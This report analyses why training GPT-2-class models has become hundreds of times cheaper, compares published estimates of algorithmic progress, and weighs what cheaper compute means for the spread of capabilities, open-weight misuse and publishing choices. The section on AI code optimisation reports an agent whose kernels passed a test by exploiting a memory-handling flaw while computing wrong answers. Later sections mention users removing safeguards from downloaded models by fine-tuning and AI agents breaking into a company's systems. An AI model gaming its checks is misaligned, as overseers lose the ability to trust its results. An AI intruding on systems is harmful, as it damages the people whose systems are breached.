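Karpathy believes that GPT-2 processed about 100 billion tokens in its 2019 training run, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to 9 × 10^20 operations. The 32 TPU devices, each with a peak of about 420 trillion operations a second, could have done nine times as many in a week, so utilisation was about 11%.

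| | 2019 | January 2026 | Gain | Halvings of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per dollar | 1.9 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 6.3 times | 2.7 |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5 times | 2.2 |
| Operations needed | 9 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21 times | 4.4 |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590 times | 9.2 |

Chips and utilisation account for 4.9 of the 9.2 halvings, or 53%. The total and the share due to chips are fairly reliable, but the split between utilisation and operations depends on how much text GPT-2 processed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a researcher who studies these trends, estimates that the token count could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If GPT-2 processed three times as many tokens, OpenAI's utilisation would have been 33%, and chips and utilisation would explain only 35% of the fall. If it processed a third as many, utilisation would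 have been under 4%, and the two would explain 70%.

The same post splits the savings behind llm.c's $672 run differently. It attributes a tenfold gain to chips and a threefold gain to fewer operations, which leaves about 2.25 times for software that uses the chips better. But its peak rate for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second, is the chip's 8-bit rate, or its 16-bit rate with the speedup for skipping zeros. With the ordinary 16-bit rate, the gain from chips halves to about 5.5 times and the gain from software doubles to about 4.5 times. That agrees with the table above, though both calculations rely on the same guess about tokens.

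In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes roughly splits nanochat's 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from chips, 2.5 from software optimisation, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. He presents these numbers as a plausibility check and says he is not an expert on training. By his estimates, chips and software still account for about two fifths of the total, which is within the range above.

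### Why fewer operations were enough

nanochat's January run used 16,704 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 8.8 billion tokens. That is about an eleventh of what GPT-2 probably processed. Each token also took a little over half as many operations, because the model is smaller.

Better text explains much of this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and probably went through them about ten times. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, which was large enough that he didn't need to repeat any. Some of the saving therefore comes from having more text and knowing how much to use, as well as from choosing better text. The filtering may also favour the kind of question used in CORE, in which case the gain would be smaller on other tasks.

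Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested data and learning methods separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Each run used up to 10^19 operations, a similar scale to nanochat's at about a quarter of the total. Changing only the data from the 2019 version to the 2025 one cut the operations needed by a factor of 12. Changing only the recipe, which includes the network's design and the optimiser, cut them by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut them by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, which is less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

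This supports the view that most of nanochat's 21-fold saving came from data, but it doesn't establish the exact share. Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and tuned only a few settings, and they expect some design changes to help more in larger models. They also did not measure the optimiser's effect separately.

### What the record logs can separate

After January, Karpathy and other contributors kept lowering nanochat's training time, and the leaderboard names the main change behind each record.

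| Date in 2026 | Main change | Training time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 hours | |
| 2 February | 8-bit numbers in most layers | 2.91 hours | 4% |
| 5 February | Twice as much text per step | 2.76 hours | 5% |
| 3 March | NVIDIA's ClimbMix text collection | 2.02 hours | 27% |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 hours | 11% |

At the same rental price, the last of these runs costs $43, a thousandth of the 2019 figure. *Train your own ChatGPT*, a blog post by the software company Apidog, mentions a later record of 1.65 hours.

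The 8-bit numbers cut training time by only 4%, although an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Part of the work stayed at 16 bits, and the model learned slightly less from each step, so some of the extra speed went into making up for that.

The log has limits as evidence. Seven identical runs for the 3 March record scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE, and only four of them beat GPT-2's 0.2565, so a gain of 4% or 5% measured on a single run could partly be luck. Contributors also changed more than the named item between records, such as cutting the model from 26 layers to 24 when the text collection changed. No entry gives the effect of a single kernel. FlashAttention and fused operations were already part of the software that nanochat started from, so their benefit is part of the rise from 11% to 50% utilisation, along with the benefits of better compilers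 and faster links.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a related competition, gives a better idea of how much systems work still matters at this scale. Contestants train a small model to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s as fast as they can. According to Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many of nanochat's improvements came from this competition. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate how many operations each record-setting run needed. It found that nearly all the speedup since 2024 came from using fewer operations, and that everything else made training only about 1.1 times faster. The contestants began with highly optimised code, so the small figure mostly indicates that earlier systems researchers had left little to gain on that hardware.

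### Why systems software is hard to place

Software that raises utilisation clearly lowers the cost of training when the model and the chips stay the same. In practice, developers use the improvement to train larger models on larger clusters, where chips spend more time waiting for one another. Byrnes imagines a company that trains at 60% utilisation, buys more chips and falls to 40% because the links between them can't keep up. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes the run 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who compares one year with the next will see only that the company has more chips at the same utilisation.

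Reported utilisation is a poor measure of how much systems research has achieved. Rajbhandari and colleagues kept utilisation above 30% on 400 V100s in 2019, and DeepSeek reached about 40% on 2,048 H800s five years later. This small increase understates the progress, because the older software could not have trained DeepSeek's model on those chips at anything close to 40% utilisation.

An analyst who counts the engineers' 1.5-times gain as algorithmic progress and also counts the new chips at full value is counting the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this double counting explains part of a well-known estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of four a year. Amodei's examples include running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes feels odd correcting someone who knows far more about training than he does, and Amodei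 may instead be including gains from data.

The savings from 8-bit arithmetic are also hard to credit to one field, because the 8-bit unit is part of the chip, the library that uses it is systems software, and the training method that tolerates the rounding is algorithmic research. If an analyst measures nanochat against the H100's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit peak, price-performance doubles and utilisation falls. The training cost is the same either way, but the choice changes how the savings are divided between hardware and software.

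Researchers also disagree about how to classify FlashAttention. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) treats it as an algorithmic advance. Josephson's team tested it on a small version of GPT-2 together with two changes to the network, and the combination had the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much computing. By a strict count of operations, FlashAttention would be slightly less efficient, because it does some of the arithmetic twice.

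The larger difficulty is that some methods are practical only because of systems software. Without a kernel that makes attention workable on very long texts, nobody would have started a run on such texts, so the kernel does more than reduce the cost of existing runs. Patel and Han think that making methods practical was the main value of most work on models and kernels between 2019 and 2025. Their view is reasonable, and it implies that the 590-fold fall in the cost of training GPT-2 leaves out much of what systems researchers accomplished, because GPT-2 was small enough to train without their later work.

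### What the published estimates measure

Most estimates of progress in training cover only the number of operations. The standard one is historical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a formula that predicts a model's error (L) from its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D):

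L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. They then replaced N and D with effective sizes that grow each year, N × e^(g × years) and D × e^(h × years), and fitted g and h to the real models. If h were 0.7, for example, a model would do as well as one a year older that had trained on twice as much text. Their central result is that the operations needed for a given error fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

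Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, describes a serious weakness in this approach, which assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the effects of the two advantages, and the true rate could be much lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance by test results instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score (C) per model, and related it to the operations used in training (F):

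C = k × log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models of different sizes within a generation share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The number of operations needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a factor of four, using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 to 50.

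The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, then measures how fast this minimum fell from 2023 to 2025. The weighted average across levels is a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold.

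This method measures the compute needed to catch up to an existing level of capability. A developer can catch up with very little compute by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), but the method doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. Differences between companies can also look like progress. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 244 million, which is absurd. MIRI itself expects a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

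In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together, the features they tested and the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9 at the smallest scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

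The gain from the transformer grew with scale. Compared with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, it needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended the trend to the largest typical training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text, which both help more at larger scale, account for 88% of that gain, measured in halvings of the computing needed. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and a small error in the trend would change the total a lot.

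If they are right, systems and hardware research deserves some credit for the gains attributed to algorithms in these estimates. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Developers obtained the rest through much larger runs, which they could afford and manage because they had cheaper chips and software that could keep thousands of them busy. The transformer also processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, so it suits GPUs much better than the LSTM does.

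Prices reflect more of the systems and hardware research. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the lowest price of running each model from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the price of a given test score fell. For the most cost-effective models, it fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They then looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to costs because any hosting company can offer them. After they divided out a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

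They call this remainder algorithmic progress, but it includes every saving that isn't in the price-performance figure, such as those from serving software like vLLM, faster attention kernels, mixture-of-experts models and distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it, but the price data can't confirm this because they don't show whether a hosting company saved money through a better kernel or a smaller model. The size of the remainder also depends on the hardware figure. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, the remainder is about 2.6 times a year.

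| Estimate | Period | What fell | Yearly gain | Stated uncertainty | Includes systems software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Operations for a given prediction error | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | No |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Operations, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 times | Sensitive to the trend | No |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Operations for a given test score in small models | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | No |
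| Ho, Denain and colleagues | To 2025 | Operations for a given capability score | 6 times | 1 to 50 | No |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Fewest operations of any model at a given level | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (forecast) | No |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Price of a given test score, after hardware | About 3 times | 1.5 to 6.8 on one test | Yes, but not separately |

The estimates differ because they measure different things. Low figures come from small models and published recipes, and high ones from recent models that may have learned from larger models or been trained for the tests. The high figures are more useful for forecasting when a given capability will become cheap, and the low ones for estimating how fast research improves training from scratch. All but the price estimate are of little use for measuring the effect of systems research, because a kernel that doubles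 utilisation leaves the number of operations unchanged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four of the available measures and notes that the price-based rate is close to the training-based one. But only the price-based rate includes kernels and serving software, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

### AI systems that optimise code

AI systems that write kernels could help developers approach full hardware utilisation sooner and adapt software to each new chip faster, but they can't push utilisation past 100%.

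nanochat's record of 9 March is a small, well-documented example. All the improvements came from an AI agent that ran its own experiments on a 12-layer model, without human direction. They also worked on the 24-layer model and cut its training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy repeated the run five times and got an average CORE score of 0.269, comfortably above GPT-2's. The leaderboard doesn't divide the 11% between faster code and better learning.

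In May 2025, Google announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that proposes and tests changes to programs, had sped up a matrix multiplication kernel for its Gemini models by 23%. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which suggests that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. At Google's level of spending, 1% is worth a lot of money, but it would take many such improvements to match the yearly gain from new chips.

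Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the same approach to other systems problems later that year, including how to spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model evenly over chips. They reported speedups of up to five times over existing solutions. They argue that systems research suits AI agents because a program can run each proposed solution and time it. A kernel can be tested this way, but the method is much less suited to deciding which problem to work on or whether a design will still make sense on the next chip.

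Automatic testing has also produced false results. KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from early 2025, checks whether a model's kernel gives the right results and runs faster than PyTorch. Without extra help, the best models of the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Also in early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users soon found that some of the kernels did not compute the answer. The agent had found a flaw in how the test handled memory that let them pass anyway, and Sakana acknowledged the error. Running a kernel on new inputs and checking whether its speed exceeds the chip's theoretical limit can help catch such errors.

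Anthropic has since reported the largest improvement. On its test of optimising training code, its models achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic measured this itself, and the speedup depends heavily on the starting code, as FlashAttention's gains did. If the amount of arithmetic stays the same, code that can be made 52 times as fast must have started below 2% utilisation. A frontier training run at 40% utilisation has far less room to improve. The test is good evidence that the models have become much better at optimisation, but it is a poor guide to how much cheaper training will get.

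No evidence yet shows that AI-written code is making overall costs fall faster, but the available evidence is too old to rule it out. The price data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025. Training time for nanochat fell by 41% in less than six weeks, but contributors often make large gains early in a new project, and better training text accounted for more of this gain than the AI agent's changes did.

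### Accounting and causes

A split like the one for GPT-2 divides a fall in cost among its causes, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one of them. A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes this point about cheap computing. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trial and error, and if each experiment had cost twice as much, they would have run fewer and probably missed some of the ideas. The split would credit those ideas to algorithms, even though cheaper chips helped produce them.

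The same applies to a single paper. FlashAttention made one GPT-2 training run 1.7 times as fast as it was with NVIDIA's own code, but a similar speedup would have come before long without the paper, because NVIDIA already had fused attention kernels and other groups were working on the problem. Estimating the paper's effect requires knowing how many months later somebody else would have released an equally good kernel, and none of the estimates above includes that information.

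## Who gains when training becomes cheaper, and does misuse become easier?

Cheaper training lets small developers build models that only large ones could afford before, and it lets large developers build better models for the same money. Large developers therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and smaller ones can afford it some years later. Cheaper training has a limited effect on misuse, because a malicious group seldom needs to train a model when it can download one.

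### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set out the standard model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2025. It has one equation:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance, which determines how many operations a dollar buys, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much performance those operations produce. Utilisation has no separate term, but it fits most naturally into f_h because a better kernel gives a developer more useful operations per dollar.

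Both functions improve over time, which produces both the performance effect and the access effect. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017. Training one to the same accuracy cost $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year.

They then imagine three developers: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller company, and an individual. A model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. As efficiency improves, the leading company reaches the threshold first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the leader has a more capable model. If Capability X is dangerous, the leader encounters it first, and everyone else gets it later even if the leader never releases its model.

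Specialised biological models may be an exception. Pilz and colleagues warn that such models could be dangerous without being expensive, in which case a large budget gives no head start. According to their paper, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train. That would cost about $140 with the chips and rent in the earlier example.

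### How long a capability stays expensive

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls threefold a year. To come within a budget of $1 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes

years = log(100) ÷ log(3) = 4.2

Once training costs have fallen a hundredfold, a developer who spends $100 million gets what would have cost $10 billion at the start. How long this takes depends heavily on how fast costs fall.

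| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 4.5 times | 3.1 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 1.7 |

Published estimates of progress span roughly this range. The 4.5-fold row combines a threefold yearly fall in operations with the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance.

If the cost of training falls threefold each year, a single advance in systems research that halves the cost for everyone brings a capability within reach log(2) ÷ log(3) years sooner, or about seven and a half months. If another group would have published the same method six months later, the earlier publication does not hasten a capability due in four years. It matters only for capabilities that come within reach during those six months, unless it also speeds up other research.

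In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe the time before others catch up with the leading developer as a critical period. During this period, the developer can warn governments about what its model can do. Security teams can use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a similar one, and companies that make DNA to order can start screening their orders.

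How much time defenders need depends on the threat. A software company may fix a flaw in weeks, though its customers can take much longer to install the fix. Defenders with a good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a slightly worse one, in which case even 11 years might not be enough.

### Private methods, data and growing budgets

The basic model assumes that all developers share the same improvements and have fixed budgets. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true. In practice, unequal access to improvements and changing budgets both favour the leading developers.

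Leading companies keep some of their methods private. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about how it designed and trained GPT-4 in 2023. If costs fall threefold a year for the leaders but only twofold for developers who rely on published work, those developers wait 6.6 years for a hundredfold drop instead of 4.2. By then, the leaders get about 15 times as much from each dollar as the other developers do. Systems research probably widens this gap less than other kinds of AI research, since NVIDIA sells its chips to anyone it legally can and many of the best kernels are free.

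Epoch AI reports that training costs at the top have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leader's $100 million budget would become $19 billion after 4.2 years. The small developer would still reach the old capability by then, but the leader would be outspending it 19,000 to one instead of 100 to one. Leading budgets can't keep growing this fast for many more years, and some small developers raise more money too. One that doubled its budget every year would reach the old capability in only 2.6 years.

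A lack of good data can hold back a developer who has enough compute. If one company owns the best text in some field, cheaper chips don't help its rivals much. Patel and Han found that better text did more than better methods, which makes this limit more important than it looked in 2023. But large public collections such as FineWeb-Edu are free, and a small developer can also train on a larger model's answers.

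### The case for convergence

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost nothing to gain on that task. Pilz and colleagues treat ceilings as a complication. A group at MIT thinks something similar applies to language models in general.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both start at $1,000, and both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Prediction error (L) depends on the number of operations (C) according to a published scaling law:

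L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of training removes. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction in the rest takes far more computing than the one before. The gap between the two developers therefore grows at first and then shrinks. These figures follow from their formula:

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's removable error | Leader's removable error | Gap |
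|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years, or after about nine years under an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, so the timing is quite uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only run models. They reason that if running a model costs a tenth as much, a user can run one ten times as large, which corresponds to 100 times as much training. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but among models of a fixed size the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

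It isn't obvious that a small gap in prediction error means a small gap in usefulness, and the same group has since qualified its claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on how one measures performance. Let P(C) be the performance from C operations, and let the computing of two developers grow by factors of a and b a year, with b larger. They call a measure meek if

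P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C) → 0 as t grows

Any measure with an upper limit passes this test, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without a limit generally passes only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is very slow. A measure that rises with log C fails, because the gap widens by the same amount every year.

The gap between two models can narrow on one measure while widening on another. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while a model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The models differ by less than one percentage point on single steps, but the better one can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

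Cheaper training may affect two kinds of misuse differently. Some misuse requires only a model good enough to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Small developers will eventually have such a model, and restricting their chips can only delay this. Fogelson and colleagues say the leaders' advantage may last when the harm depends on how many targets attackers can hit or how quickly they can adapt to a defender. *AI* (2026), an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy brief on the original paper, suggests that governments may have to look beyond chips to data, algorithms and new research.

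The two models are more compatible than their titles imply. Both predict that any fixed capability will spread. They differ on whether leaders will keep a useful advantage, which matters to defenders because those who rely on the leaders' models need that advantage. Pilz and colleagues' model seems the better guide over the next few years, because leaders' budgets are still growing and developers increasingly want AI to do long tasks. The MIT argument is strongest for narrow tasks such as chess, where a cheap phone can already beat the world champion and further progress makes no difference to a human opponent.

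### Why cheaper training can raise spending

When DeepSeek published its efficient models, some commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. An essay from Epoch AI argued that they would probably buy more. A rebound effect occurs when people respond to a cheaper resource by using more of it. If the effect is strong enough, total spending rises, but this is not guaranteed. Greater efficiency usually reduces total use in energy markets but has often increased it in water markets.

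The essay's argument turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when its price falls relative to other things. In the simplest textbook version, where the elasticity is a constant σ, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by this factor:

(new relative price ÷ old relative price)^(1 − σ)

If the price halves and σ is 2, buyers use four times as much and spend twice as much. If σ is 1, spending doesn't change. If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

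The price of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000. That share then fell, even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as a person who owns one good smartphone has little use for a second.

If AI stopped at roughly the level of a good chatbot, then once everyone had one, halving the computing per answer would roughly halve total computing use. If AI systems can replace more and more human work, they have a far larger market to grow into, and spending should keep rising. Cheaper training also makes bigger training runs more attractive, as long as the new methods still work at larger scale. Distillation, however, mainly helps others copy what a large model can already do, so it gives the leading developer less reason to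 spend more.

Spending on AI chips rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, because companies may have spent more after seeing what larger models could do. Demand was not saturated in mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest data-centre companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

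If the rebound is strong, much of the benefit of systems research goes into larger frontier models. Small developers may also lose some of their savings, because strong demand for chips raises the price of renting them.

### Training a model or downloading one

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues also assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves. This is the least realistic of their assumptions when it comes to misuse, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

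Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points. The gap therefore hasn't been closing, but this isn't a fair test of the MIT argument because the companies that release these models don't have fixed budgets.

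The lag is longer on some measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten. Public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, adds that standard test set-ups leave out the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

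Even doubled, a lag of four months is much shorter than the 4.2 years in the example above. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, shows why. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $8 million with the chips from the earlier example. If that cost fell threefold each year, a group with $100,000 would have to wait four years to afford the same run, and it would still need the data and the engineers, but it could download the model on the day of its release.

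Safeguards are easier to remove when a model's parameters can be downloaded, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once the parameters are public, users can get round the safeguards or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples). The developer can't recall the copies, and malicious users have no reason to install a safer version.

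Fine-tuning takes little computing. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token of training, so training on 100 million tokens would take 17 chip-hours, or $35, at 40% utilisation. An inexperienced group that reached only a tenth of that efficiency would pay $350. Memory is the harder part. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state fills more than 130 H100s, but software like ZeRO can divide it among them, and the group would need the chips only briefly. Smaller models mostly avoid this memory problem.

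| Step | Approximate cost of computing | Saving if compute costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model like Kimi K2.5 | $8 million | $4 million |
| Download its parameters | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tune a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens | $35 to $350 | $17 to $175 |
| Produce a billion tokens with an open-weight model | $20 to $90 | $10 to $45 |

The last row uses the two prices per million tokens that NVIDIA cites for its B200 and H100. A larger model would cost more.

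### Where cheaper compute makes a difference

Halving the cost of compute saves the most money on training, but few malicious groups would train a large model at either price. Such groups would save only a few dollars on fine-tuning. Running the model at scale is the most price-sensitive thing they would do.

An attacker who uses 100,000 tokens on each of 10,000 targets needs a billion tokens. A $10,000 server running DeepSeek-V3 at about 20 tokens a second would take 19 months to produce them. Software that made the server four times as fast would cut this to under five months. The attacker could also rent chips and finish much sooner, but the owner of the chips might notice. Efficiency research therefore helps attackers most when they need both privacy and a large volume of tokens. A person who wants one answer about one dangerous procedure gains hardly anything from it.

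Small models are improving as well. RedMonk (2026) notes that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 15% on a test of school mathematics in July 2023, while one with 8 billion scored 93% in May 2026. Most of this progress must come from better training, because the size of the model hardly changed. The test is now too easy to reveal much about dangerous skills, but the gain indicates how much more an ordinary computer can do. The strongest open models, however, are getting larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tom Tunguz, so even at 4 bits each they would fill the memory of five Rubin chips.

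Cheaper training also affects misuse indirectly, through the companies that release models. When a final training run costs $8 million, many companies and governments can afford to train a model near the frontier, and everyone gets access if just one of them publishes its model. If the run cost $800 million, fewer could afford it, and they could more easily agree to hold back a dangerous model. This is probably the largest effect of efficiency research on misuse, but it depends as much on companies' release decisions as on the price. Defenders who plan around the years a small group would need to train its own model will have only a few months if someone publishes an equivalent.

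Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different victims, since a technology company can start using a new model much faster than a hospital can.

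No published study seems to have traced a real attack to a fall in the price of training or running a model. To do so, investigators would have to know which model the attackers used, what they paid for computing, and what they would have done at a higher price. Cyber tests show that open-weight models can do things useful to an attacker, but they don't measure how often attackers use these models or whether they would otherwise have used something else. Attacks using models run on the attacker's own machine matter most here, but they are the hardest to count because they leave no record with a provider.

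## How can researchers decide whether to publish a systems result?

Publishing a method that cuts the cost of AI training by a factor of 1.2 will usually bring a dangerous capability forward by two months at most. The decision to publish is harder when the method changes who can train a model or lets them train it undetected. The decision also matters more when a conference or company sets a rule for hundreds of papers than when one author decides about her own.

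### Attackers, defenders and the missing patch

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It released them in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

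Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), governance researchers at Oxford, started from this dispute in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wanted to know when publishing research that people could misuse leads to more misuse and when it leads to less.

Publication helps an attacker only if he couldn't have got the knowledge another way, such as by discovering it himself or hearing it from another attacker. He also has to understand the paper and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. An original idea helps capable groups that hadn't thought of it. Code mostly helps less capable groups, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Trained parameters help people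 who can't pay for the training.

Defenders also have to be able to use what they read. Somebody has to work on a defence, an effective one has to exist, and people have to adopt it without too much burden.

Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well. Attackers would often find the flaw anyway, programmers can often fix it within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it. So security researchers usually warn the software's maker, wait for the fix and then publish. Discoveries in other fields meet the conditions less well. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help people protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

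Security researchers wait for a fix before publishing, but researchers who did the same with a general speed-up would never publish, because there is no flaw to fix. If a kernel halves the cost of running a model, no update can deny scammers the saving while leaving it for everyone else. People can defend themselves against particular uses of AI, such as fake voices, but they would need the same defences if the kernel had never appeared.

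Defenders also get the speed-up. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice over the phone. Screening phone calls for such fakes might take a lot of computing, and it would also mean monitoring people's calls and sometimes flagging genuine ones. A faster kernel helps only with the computing, so it is useful to an email company that screens billions of messages but does little for a defender who has to persuade people to stop trusting familiar voices.

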